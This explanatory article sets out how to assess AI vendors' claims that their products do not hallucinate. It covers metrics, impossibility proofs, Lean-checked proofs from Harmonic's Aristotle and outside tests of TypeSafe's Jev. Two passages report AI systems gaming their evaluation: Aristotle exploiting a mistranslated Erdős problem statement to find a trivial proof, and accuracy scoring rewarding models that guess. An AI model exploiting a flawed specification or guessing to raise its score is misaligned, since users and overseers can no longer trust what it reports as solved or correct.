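# How to Evaluate AI Vendors' Reliability Claims at Product Launch

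## What does a reliability claim at launch actually say?

AI companies usually launch a new product with claims about how well it works, before outsiders have had time to test it. Many of these launch claims concern reliability, meaning how often the system is right and what it does when it can't be. The question became pressing with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They write by predicting which words come next, and they can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. A false or unsupported output presented as if it were correct is usually called a hallucination. A bank or hospital can't easily put a system that hallucinates in front of its customers, so vendors have a strong reason to claim that their systems don't hallucinate, or hallucinate less.

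Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* ties reliability to "a particular scope and acceptable level of performance", and gives the example of a team that sets its target accuracy and failure thresholds before launch, then validates the system against them. Public claims tend to be looser. When the startup Alembic announced a system for analysing business data in 2024, its chief executive, Tomás Puig, told VentureBeat, "We basically immunized our GenAI from ever hallucinating." Scaled Cognition, a Californian AI lab, raised $100 million on a similar promise. The Next Web's *Scaled Cognition raises $100M to build AI that won't hallucinate* quotes its lead investor, Vinod Khosla, on "a model that will not give you a wrong answer". The makers of Jev also launched it as a model that can't hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), published a month after GPT-5 was released,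 makes the more modest claim that GPT-5 has "significantly fewer hallucinations especially when reasoning", though they still occur. Another common claim is a bare percentage, such as "99% accurate".

### The five parts of a checkable claim

To check any of these claims, an outsider needs to know the exact product version, the task, the population of cases, the measure, and the comparator.

It can be hard to tell which version of a model a score describes. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in September at five effort settings, and its score on the firm's overall index ranged from 58 to 66 depending on the setting. Anthropic's servers also send requests flagged by its safety filters to an older Claude model, which produced about 4% of the output in that test. For the earlier Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) had recorded such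 handovers in about 8% of tasks. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. A buyer who sees a Fable 5 score needs to know which set it came from.

The task is what the system has to do, such as answer a factual question from memory or summarise a contract. The population is the set of cases it has to handle, and changing the population alone can change scores a lot. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, that had become too easy to tell models apart. Most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed. Results also vary with subject matter. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, found that no single laboratory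 led in all six of the test's domains, which include law, health and software engineering, and that three laboratories each had the top model in at least one.

Scaled Cognition describes its model as more accurate than "frontier models", the most capable ones on the market, but The Next Web's account doesn't name any of them. A score of 95% would be a large improvement on an existing process that scores 80%, but worse than current clerks who score 99%.

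OpenAI's remark about GPT-5 is vague, but readers can complete it from a table in the same article. The version is gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small model in the GPT-5 family. The task is answering short factual questions that have one right answer, and the population is SimpleQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of such questions. The measure is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, and the comparator is o4-mini, an older OpenAI model. The completed claim is that gpt-5-thinking-mini answers 26% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, compared with 75% for o4-mini.

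Anyone with access to the two models can check that. It is also much narrower than the original, covering one small model and one kind of question. The table doesn't compare GPT-5 with and without reasoning, so it doesn't support the words "especially when reasoning." The full figures also show that the newer model got slightly fewer questions right, 22% against 24%, which the short version left out. Its errors fell because it declined to answer 52% of the questions, compared with 1% for o4-mini.

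The sweeping claims from Alembic and Khosla are harder to refute than they look. One wrong answer should be enough to refute "will not give you a wrong answer", but a vendor that has fixed none of the five parts can reply to any counterexample that the tester used an old version, asked for something outside the intended task, or found an error that doesn't count as a hallucination. The last reply can be plausible because definitions of hallucination differ. OpenAI treats every wrong answer on SimpleQA as a hallucination. Other tests compare a document with its sources and count whatever the sources don't support, so a true statement could fail and a false one copied from a bad source could pass.

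Some launch language makes no testable claim. VentureBeat's report on Alembic uses the word "breakthrough", and Scaled Cognition brands its output "Super-Reliable Intelligence". A reader can sort such phrases by trying to describe a test result that would show them to be false. No result would do that for "breakthrough". The law similarly distinguishes factual claims from mere praise, which lawyers call puffery. Puig's "immunized" sounds like praise, but "from ever hallucinating" is an objective claim, even with "basically" in front of it. In "significantly fewer hallucinations", a test could refute "fewer", but "significantly" means little without a number.

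### Accuracy, detection, abstention and calibration

Accuracy is the share of cases in a stated set that a system gets right. This is the natural reading of "99% accurate", but it can mislead badly when the cases that matter are rare. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 bags contain a weapon, a bag scanner that never raises an alarm is right about the other 990 and is therefore 99% accurate. Its detection rate, the share of weapons it finds, is zero. (Specialists also call this sensitivity or recall.) Quoting the detection rate alone is no better, since a scanner that raises an alarm at every bag has a detection rate of 100%.

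Language models can also abstain, meaning that they refuse to answer or say they don't know. Accuracy counts an abstention as an error. In an example from OpenAI's article, a model is asked for a stranger's birthday. A guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" scores nothing, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. OpenAI argues that accuracy rankings have therefore pushed developers towards models that guess. Claims about hallucinations have the opposite weakness. A product that refuses every question never hallucinates, so "hallucination-free" means little without an abstention rate.

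A system can attach a confidence score to its answer instead of answering flatly or refusing. Some tests collect these scores. For example, the prompt for HLE-Diamond, an academic exam of 1,000 questions, includes an instruction to give a confidence score with every answer, according to Artificial Analysis. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated system is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence.

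The common summary figure is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence, takes the gap in each band between average confidence and observed accuracy, ignoring its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. An invented example with 200 answers in three bands shows how it works.

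| Band | Answers | Average stated confidence | Right answers | Observed accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 50% | 18 | 45% | 5 points | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |
| Middle | 60 | 75% | 39 | 65% | 10 points | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 |
| High | 100 | 95% | 80 | 80% | 15 points | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 |

The expected calibration error is 1.0 + 3.0 + 7.5 = 11.5 percentage points. The bottom row matters more than the total for a buyer who plans to act only on the confident answers, because it shows that one in five of the answers given at 95% confidence is wrong. A low calibration error also doesn't mean that a system is good. For example, a system that always reports 50% confidence and is right half the time has a calibration error of zero.

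### What a hallucination rate is a rate of

"Hallucination rate" can refer to at least three measures, depending on what the tester divides the number of wrong answers by. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48 of every 100 questions and got 26 wrong. That is a rate of 26% if the tester divides by all questions, about 54% if by the questions it answered, and about 33% if by the 78 it failed to answer correctly (the wrong answers plus the abstentions).

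| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions the model answered | 54% | 76% |
| questions it did not answer correctly | 33% | 99% |

OpenAI uses the first row. The newer model reduced hallucinations by about two thirds as measured by the first or third row, but by less than a third as measured by the second. The second row is the closest to a user's experience, and it shows that when the newer model does answer questions like these, it is wrong more than half the time.

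AA-Omniscience uses the third denominator. The test asks factual questions without giving the model any tools, and tells it to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues define accuracy as correct answers divided by all questions, and the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

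This rate is worth measuring because it isolates what a model does when it lacks the right answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with a low rate may suit systems that can look things up, because it will detect when a lookup is needed. But readers can easily mistake the rate for the chance that an answer is wrong.

Two models can have very different hallucination rates and still give wrong answers to nearly the same share of questions. In 2025 Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. In September 2026, on the same version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, nearly three times as high. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model didn't get right. Haiku's 26% therefore applies to 84% of the questions, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Fable 5.1's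 72.6% applies to only 32.8%, so it answered about 24% wrongly. Haiku gave fewer right answers than wrong ones, while Fable 5.1 gave almost three right answers for each wrong one.

The same arithmetic applies to Artificial Analysis's comparison of Fable 5.1 with its predecessor. The hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, but wrong answers rose only from about 22% to about 24% of all questions, and a gain in right answers offset that increase. The firm's description of the rate also doesn't quite match its formula. It describes the 72.6% as the share of missed questions that the model attempted. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of all questions, so by that description the rate would be 80%. The difference presumably comes from partially correct answers, which count as attempts but not as hallucinations.

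Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current 3,000-question version of the test, also reports a net score, which is the percentage of questions right minus the percentage wrong. Readers can use it to work out the percentage of wrong answers even where the page doesn't give it. Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answered 22% of all questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply an accuracy of about 59%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, so its accuracy can be at most about 49%.

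| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 49% | 4% | 2% to 4% |

Google could truthfully advertise the lowest hallucination rate, and Anthropic the highest accuracy. Which model is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the good a right one does. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and Carbon wins by that measure. Fable 5.1 overtakes it only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.54 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for someone brainstorming quiz questions, but it is hard to imagine for a pharmacist.

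### Why outside evidence is thinnest at launch

Until a product is on sale, only the vendor and the people it gives access to can run it. The evidence Puig described to VentureBeat was private briefings to large companies and endorsements from experts at Nvidia and at customers he didn't name. Scaled Cognition had a named customer, the call-centre company Genesys, which is better evidence, though Genesys is also an investor. Some vendors give testers early access. Anthropic let Artificial Analysis test Fable 5.1 before release, and Artificial Analysis published the higher hallucination rate along with the record accuracy. Independent testers could not test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public.

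People with early access also usually ask too few questions to reliably find rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 questions, a 50-question demonstration has about a 95% chance of missing it. After buying the product, customers who ask it a million questions will encounter the fault about a thousand times.

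## Can any AI system be guaranteed not to hallucinate?

Testing can show that a fault is rare but not that it never occurs, so a vendor that promises its system will never hallucinate needs an argument based on how the system works. The theorems that seem to rule out any such argument for language models all rest on assumptions that a vendor can avoid, usually by building a system that answers fewer questions. Their titles encourage readers to think the results are more general.

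### What the impossibility proofs assume

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) examines models that have only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which a model can't work out from any rule. If such a fact is missing from the training data, the model can't tell the true version from the many false ones that sound just as plausible. Because people write about facts like these, a model that imitates real text well will too, and most of the statements it makes up will be false.

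Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the pieces of information that it generates with a given probability turn up about equally often in real text. (This is a different property from the match between stated confidence and accuracy.) Their simplest bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

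Here n is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact, and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appeared. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many more.

Suppose M is 20%, n is 100 million, and false statements outnumber facts so heavily that their ratio hardly matters. The last term is then 0.07 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate in at least 19.9% of its statements of this kind. If the model's miscalibration is 20 points, the bound drops below zero and no longer implies that the model must hallucinate at all.

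Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Developers train models further after pretraining, which can reduce hallucination but make the models less calibrated. The bound also doesn't apply to facts that the training data repeat many times, such as the titles of well-known papers, or to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

Giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under the same assumptions about facts, a model that makes statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, calibrated or not. The assumptions are that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that few of them are. If one unseen statement in a million is true, and unseen statements make up 10% of a model's output, nearly all of that 10% should be false.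 This follows only if the model can't tell true unseen statements from false ones. The theorem doesn't cover questions where it can, such as some that it can answer by adding or looking something up.

In the technical paper behind its 2025 article, OpenAI extended the argument to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know". The proof starts from an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Anyone can turn a language model into a sorter by checking whether the probability it assigns to a statement exceeds a threshold. For a model without prompts, the result is

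error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

The sorting error is the share of statements the model missorts when given an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and δ measures miscalibration. If the other terms are small, a model that missorts 10% of statements will write errors at least about 20% of the time.

Hallucinations have several causes, some of which developers can fix. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in steps, spells the word out and counts correctly. But reasoning can't recover a stranger's birthday that isn't in the training data.

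The rest of the paper supports OpenAI's point that accuracy scoring encourages guessing, which is an argument about incentives and not a proof that models must guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined give no credit for "I don't know". The researchers propose stating a penalty in the question itself. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and an abstention scores 0. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

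p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, then compared its two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

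*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a much broader claim, which covers every model that a computer can run. It defines hallucination as a mismatch between a model's output and a "ground truth" that fixes one correct output for every input. The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique from set theory. It lists every model in the rows of a table and every possible question in the columns. It then constructs a world in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question in that world. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

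The proof sets the correct answers after the models have given theirs. It therefore shows that every model would be wrong in some conceivable world, but it doesn't show that a model must be wrong about chemistry or contract law in the real one. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real world, but the real world needn't contain the questions that the proof constructs. They also list real tasks that would take current models too long, such as writing out every string of n letters in a two-letter alphabet. The number of strings doubles with each added letter, so any fast program will fail at this, but the failure would matter to few buyers. Their definition would count "I don't know" as a mismatch, yet they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their general theorem doesn't apply to models that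 draw on outside knowledge through databases, search engines or calculators, as many commercial products do.

An AI system can be wrong on infinitely many possible questions and still rarely make an error. Suppose that half of the questions people ask are one word long, a quarter are two words long, and so on. There are infinitely many possible questions of more than 20 words, but fewer than one in a million questions asked would be that long. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to prove that enough correct training data can push the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes.

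The model in Suzuki and colleagues' proof memorises pairs of questions and answers, and returns a blank for anything else. To cover questions of up to 20 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, it would need more than 10^30 training examples by their formula. They offer the model as a rebuttal rather than a practical design, and note that realistic assumptions about language would reduce the number of examples. They do show that the diagonal argument can't explain why products hallucinate in practice. It is still an open question how low the hallucination rate can go with the data companies have, and even a negligible rate does not guarantee that a system will never hallucinate.

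### What abstention costs

OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that models can abstain. Its technical paper describes a system that would never hallucinate because it would use only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. This system would be badly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, since it wouldn't imitate ordinary text, but that wouldn't matter to its users.

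*Introducing the First Hallucination-Free LLM* (Liberty, 2024) announces Luna, a model from the database company Pinecone that "never hallucinates — ever". Luna answers nearly every question with some version of "I don't know", and the post lists its scores for coding, task completion and usefulness as 0%. The post, which is dated 1 April and ends by promoting Pinecone's database, is clearly an April Fools' joke, but it is right that a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, and that doing so makes it less useful.

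Vendors more often sell a model that abstains when it seems unsure. Abstaining can lower the error rate a lot, but it can't guarantee that the model won't hallucinate, because the model's estimate of its own certainty can be wrong. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained often and still gave many wrong answers. The consistency check has the same weakness, since a model that makes the same mistake twice will pass it. A database with exact matching avoids the problem because a question either matches an entry or doesn't.

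A system that never errs may have to abstain even on questions that have answers. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows this for mathematics. In a theory rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, some statements have proofs, some have disproofs, and some have neither. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. A program with no time limit could do this by searching through all possible proofs, but it would run forever on statements that have neither, and its user couldn't tell an endless search from a long one. This limit doesn't apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, so a vendor's system could in principle answer every question correctly if its domain were narrow enough.

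### Lists, links and code

Vendors can also make some errors impossible by restricting what a system can output. A program that sorts customers' emails into ten departments can't send one to an eleventh. Jev is a model of this type, with fixed outputs. This restriction guarantees only that every output comes from the list, so an email about a refund may still go to technical support. The list may also contain mistakes or go out of date. If a language model selects which stored answer fits a question, it can select the wrong one even if a human editor wrote every answer. The system also can't produce an output that its makers didn't foresee.

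Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited invented cases. Software can prevent this by checking each citation against a database and linking to the document, as some legal research tools do. The user then knows that the case exists, but it may not support the sentence that cites it, a later court may have overturned it, or the tool may have missed a more relevant one. The tool also cannot cite anything outside its collection.

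Kalai and Vempala point out that there is no clear statistical reason why a model must misreport a document it has been given, because a filter could compare the output with the document and discard mismatches. But that filter would have to judge whether one passage supports another, which is much harder than checking whether a link works. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess because, as OpenAI notes, accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

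Calculations allow a stronger guarantee. If ordinary code adds up a column of sales figures, the total is right as long as the code and the figures are. But if a language model reads the question and chooses the calculation, it can choose the wrong one. A manager who asks for March sales, meaning payments received, might get a correct total of the orders placed that month. Such a system also has to decline questions that no calculation can answer, such as whether a new product will sell.

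Calling a system "deterministic" is therefore a weaker promise than it sounds. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, which makes its errors easier to reproduce and fix, but it can still give the same wrong answer every time. Suzuki and colleagues prove their own version of the inevitability theorem for deterministic models.

### What Lean guarantees about Aristotle

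Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results. Barring a bug in the kernel, Lean will reject any invalid proof, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

Harmonic, a startup co-founded by Vlad Tenev of the trading app Robinhood, built its model Aristotle around Lean. The July 2025 launch release calls Aristotle "the only AI model built from the ground up to be hallucination-free", says the company's technology "guarantees accuracy", and recommends the model for high-stakes, real-world applications. TechBriefly's *this startup claims it has solved ai hallucination problem* (2025) gives a narrower version, covering answers to mathematical reasoning questions.

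Harmonic had serious evidence for Aristotle's ability. *Aristotle* (Achim, Best and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system produced proofs that Lean accepted for five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. This matched the standard for a gold medal. The system combined a model of more than 200 billion parameters with many parallel attempts and repeated rounds of feedback from the checker. It didn't solve the sixth problem, and Lean couldn't fix that, because a checker can guarantee only the proofs that a system finds.

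For the olympiad, people at Harmonic translated each problem into Lean by hand. But Harmonic's *One month in* describes a version of Aristotle that takes problems in plain language, translates them into Lean itself, and gives the answer in both forms. Lean can't check whether either translation is faithful. The olympiad result is strong evidence that Aristotle can find proofs, but it doesn't show how often the model mistranslates a problem.

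A mistranslation can be hard to spot. For convenience, Lean's mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero. "There is a number x for which 1/x = 0" is therefore a theorem in Lean, although it is false in ordinary mathematics. A user who didn't know the convention could ask whether such a number exists, get a valid proof, and wrongly believe that it does.

Something similar happened in November 2025, when Aristotle proved in Lean Erdős problem 124, one of hundreds of open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When Nguyễn (2025) asked on the Lean community's forum, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, whether the result was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first needed to confirm that the formal statement was correct. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, then confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had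 asked the question. But Erdős had posed the problem in two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result.

In that case the Lean statement matched the published wording. For problem 480, the translation into Lean was wrong, and according to the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle exploited the error to find a trivial proof. This risk may recur, because a program that searches for any valid proof is likely to find an easy one if a badly written statement allows it.

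People can reduce the risk of such exploits by writing the statement themselves. FeedBagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* describes how Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, did this for problem 367 and left Aristotle to complete the formal proof. Aristotle has also had less ambiguous successes. Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a Lean proof from Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro as the first resolution of an Erdős problem that people regard as fully autonomous.

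A buyer also needs to check that Lean verified the whole result. Lean lets an author fill a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", and a file can contain valid proofs of minor results without one for the main theorem. *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) makes this point in a case study of an older olympiad problem, where Aristotle's output included four verified helper results. A good report lists the axioms and confirms that there are no gaps. An entry in Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, does both for a disproof of one form of an Erdős conjecture, and adds that the theorem is weaker than another version of the result.

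This guarantee covers only a narrow range of questions. Epoch AI, a research group, requires Lean proofs for a benchmark of open Erdős problems, and can include any problem that someone can state in Lean. But Buzzard noted in November 2025 that Lean's library lacked definitions needed to state the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in pure mathematics. Outside mathematics, Lean can check much less. It could verify that a drug dose follows from a formula and a patient's weight, but not that the formula suits the patient or that the nurse typed the weight correctly. Harmonic can guarantee that proofs are valid, but the phrase "guarantees accuracy" covers far more than Lean can check.

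### Alembic and Scaled Cognition

Harmonic's claim is specific enough to examine, because an outsider can run a finished proof through Lean. Outsiders have little besides endorsements to support the sweeping promises about Alembic's and Scaled Cognition's systems, and no independent test of either product appears to be public. An endorsement from a customer who hasn't seen an error doesn't show that errors are impossible.

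Both companies may still be able to offer a real but limited guarantee. Alembic analyses business data, and a system for that purpose could compute every figure with ordinary code. This would rule out invented totals, but not a mistaken conclusion about why sales rose. A call centre that used Scaled Cognition's model could run it inside software that blocks any refund above a set limit, though the model could still misunderstand what the caller wanted. These are guesses at what a guarantee might look like, and neither would justify a promise that the system is never wrong.

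A buyer who hears a vendor promise that its system won't hallucinate should ask which kind of error the system can't make and what prevents it. Harmonic can answer that a finished proof can't contain an invalid step, because Lean would reject it.

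## What did outside tests find when Jev was launched as a model that can't hallucinate?

TypeSafe AI's model, Jev, can't give an answer outside a list that the user fixes in advance. *The Dark Side of Jev* (AI Agents Simplified and Esfandiar, 2026) reports that TypeSafe released Jev on 15 September 2026, the day the company came out of stealth with a $40 million seed round.

In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026), TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, wrote that Jev "can't hallucinate", "never makes type errors", and gives "calibrated probabilities" with all its answers. A type error is an answer of the wrong kind, such as "it depends" when a program expects yes or no. He also claimed that Jev is about as intelligent as existing language models on "System One tasks", meaning quick judgements, and around a hundred times faster and more efficient.

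A model could meet one of these claims and fail the others. For example, a program that always answers "yes" never makes a type error on a yes/no question. Outside tests supported TypeSafe's claim about type errors but found that Jev's calibration was good on some tasks and very poor on others.

### How Jev answers a question

Users send Jev a text and one or more questions, and list the permitted answers to each. Jev returns a probability for every permitted answer and writes no text of its own. It takes three types of question: a Choice between named options, a Score on an ordered scale, and a yes/no question, which TypeSafe calls Noul. In its *Introduction*, TypeSafe promises answers that a customer's code can use directly.

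Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) gives the example of a support ticket from a customer whose payouts kept failing. Jev gave a 97% probability that the billing team should handle it, 89% that the customer needed a reply that day, and 7% that the customer wanted a refund. On a four-step scale from calm to angry, it gave "Frustrated" a probability of 66%. A company could send this ticket to billing automatically and have a person read any ticket where the top probability is below, say, 80%.

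An ordinary language model scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Build your own decision model* (Tahir, 2026) shows how to imitate Jev by blocking every token except the letters that stand for the options, so the model can't produce anything else. Tahir warns that without additional training, the probabilities probably reflect how likely each letter is to come next rather than how likely the answer is to be right. TypeSafe says it trained Jev to give honest probabilities, using a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions.

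### TypeSafe's evidence

Almeida invites readers of the post to check some of the claims themselves. Customers can time Jev's responses and read its prices, and a single invalid answer would refute the claim about type errors. Almeida also concedes that TypeSafe can't prove it isn't subsidising its prices.

The evidence that Jev's answers are right is weaker, because TypeSafe compared them with the answers of larger models. TypeSafe took its reference probabilities from the "largest, smartest, and most expensive external models", according to the launch post quoted in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026). *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reports that TypeSafe used the average answer of two frontier models as the reference on its own workflows.

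That comparison is useful to a customer who already pays for a large model and wants to know whether a cheaper one would give the same answers, but it doesn't show how often Jev is right. Suppose the reference is right in 90% of cases and Jev agrees with it in 95%. Jev's accuracy could then be anywhere from 85%, if the reference is right whenever the two disagree, to 95%, if Jev is right whenever they disagree.

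The comparison also can't detect errors that the models share. Tang and Zheng describe a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which Jev and three small language models marked work against a rubric. On Jev's most confident mistakes, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake. TypeSafe's reference models were larger and may share fewer of Jev's errors, but the launch post doesn't show whether they do.

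According to Tang and Zheng, TypeSafe published no results on public benchmarks and kept the architecture, training data and training reward secret. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, add that TypeSafe published no calibration measurements, so outsiders had to test its calibration claim from scratch.

### The first 28 papers

Outside tests of Jev began almost immediately after its launch. Tang and Zheng searched a preprint server on 24 and 25 September and found 28 papers about Jev or models like it, all posted between 19 and 24 September. Twenty-two tested Jev itself, five tested similar models, and one examined public software projects that use Jev. Tang and Zheng read each paper in full and recorded its comparisons, results, statistics and treatment of calibration. They used language models to help extract the data, then checked the numbers a second time against the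 papers.

The audit found that the papers don't show that restricting a model to fixed options makes it more accurate. Where Jev matched stronger models, the test was often so easy that nearly every strong model did well. Jev was usually much faster and cheaper than its rivals, but not in every setting. Its calibration varied with the task. Many researchers used it as a cheap first stage and sent the cases it was unsure about to a stronger model or a person. The quality of the papers also varied a lot.

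That last finding is a reason to be cautious about the rest. Of the 27 papers that tested a model, 12 gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results. At least seven made choices about the design, metric or threshold after seeing results. One paper on video quality redesigned its inputs several times, which raised its main score from 0.576 to 0.797.

The audit also covers only nine days of work, and every paper that names a version of Jev tested version 1.13. Tang and Zheng therefore present it as an early overview and add a checklist for future tests. Some of the studies are much stronger than average, and several later tests fill gaps in the early work.

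### Valid answers can be wrong

In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) made 23,703 calls to Jev and two small open models of the same kind. Every answer was one of the permitted options, but Jev's accuracy on the median task was only 61%.

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, found that Jev can choose the wrong option because of its name. Each option has a short name and a longer definition. One question defined "yes" as "A human should inspect this run" and "no" as "No human attention is warranted". Sun and colleagues swapped the two definitions and changed nothing else. A model that follows the definitions should then answer "no" when a human is needed.

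The researchers tried this on 1,200 questions about invoices, security alerts, customer service and the activity of AI agents. The swap changed which definition Jev chose in 32.5% of cases. When the options were named 0 and 1, the same swap changed only 2.1% of decisions, close to the 1.3% that changed when the researchers repeated a request. Jev was therefore often following the ordinary meaning of "yes" and "no" instead of the definitions.

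The swap also reduced Jev's AUC from 0.815 to 0.581. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing would get 0.5. Jev made no type errors before or after the swap, so a customer who checked only for those would not have noticed the drop.

The test is artificial, since few customers would define "yes" to mean no. The problem could still matter when a company gives a word an unusual meaning, such as calling a ticket "closed" when someone still has to answer it. Customers can easily avoid the problem by naming the options 0 and 1 and putting all the meaning in the definitions. With the definitions in their normal places, Jev was about as accurate with neutral names as with familiar ones.

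### Calibration varies with the task

Almeida's post explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy". This is weaker than the usual meaning, which is that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A model that was right 60% of the time at 90% confidence, and 40% of the time at 60% confidence, would still fit the post's description. Most outside tests found that Jev's confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but their results differed on whether its stated confidence matched its actual accuracy.

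*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) finds that Jev's probabilities on Choice questions are well calibrated. The paper covers 37 datasets and more than 346,000 requests.

Rafe and Das gave Jev 195,857 police reports of road crashes in Texas and had it answer 27 questions about each, such as whether a driver had fallen asleep. They compared its yes/no probabilities with 2,416 human judgements of what the reports stated. On average, Jev gave a probability of 4.8% to factors that were present 2.7% of the time. A safety office that added up the probabilities to estimate how common these factors are would overcount by about 80%.

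They also fitted a curve that relates the stated probability to the true one:

log-odds(true) = −0.82 + 1.63 × log-odds(stated)

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). With perfect calibration, the constant would be 0 and the slope 1. The slope of 1.63 means that Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough. By this curve, a stated 90% corresponds to an actual rate of about 94%, a stated 50% to 31%, and a stated 10% to 1%. When Rafe and Das fitted a correction of this type on half of the reports and tested it on the other half, it cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3, from 0.0231 to 0.0069.

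Islam, a data engineer at the company Verne, found the opposite problem: Jev was overconfident on customer messages from Banking77, a public dataset that sorts banking questions into 77 categories. It was right 79.5% of the time, but its average confidence was 88.1%. A correction with a single adjustable number, fitted on 50 labelled messages, cut the median calibration error on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059. Fitting it on 400 labelled messages cut the error only to 0.058.

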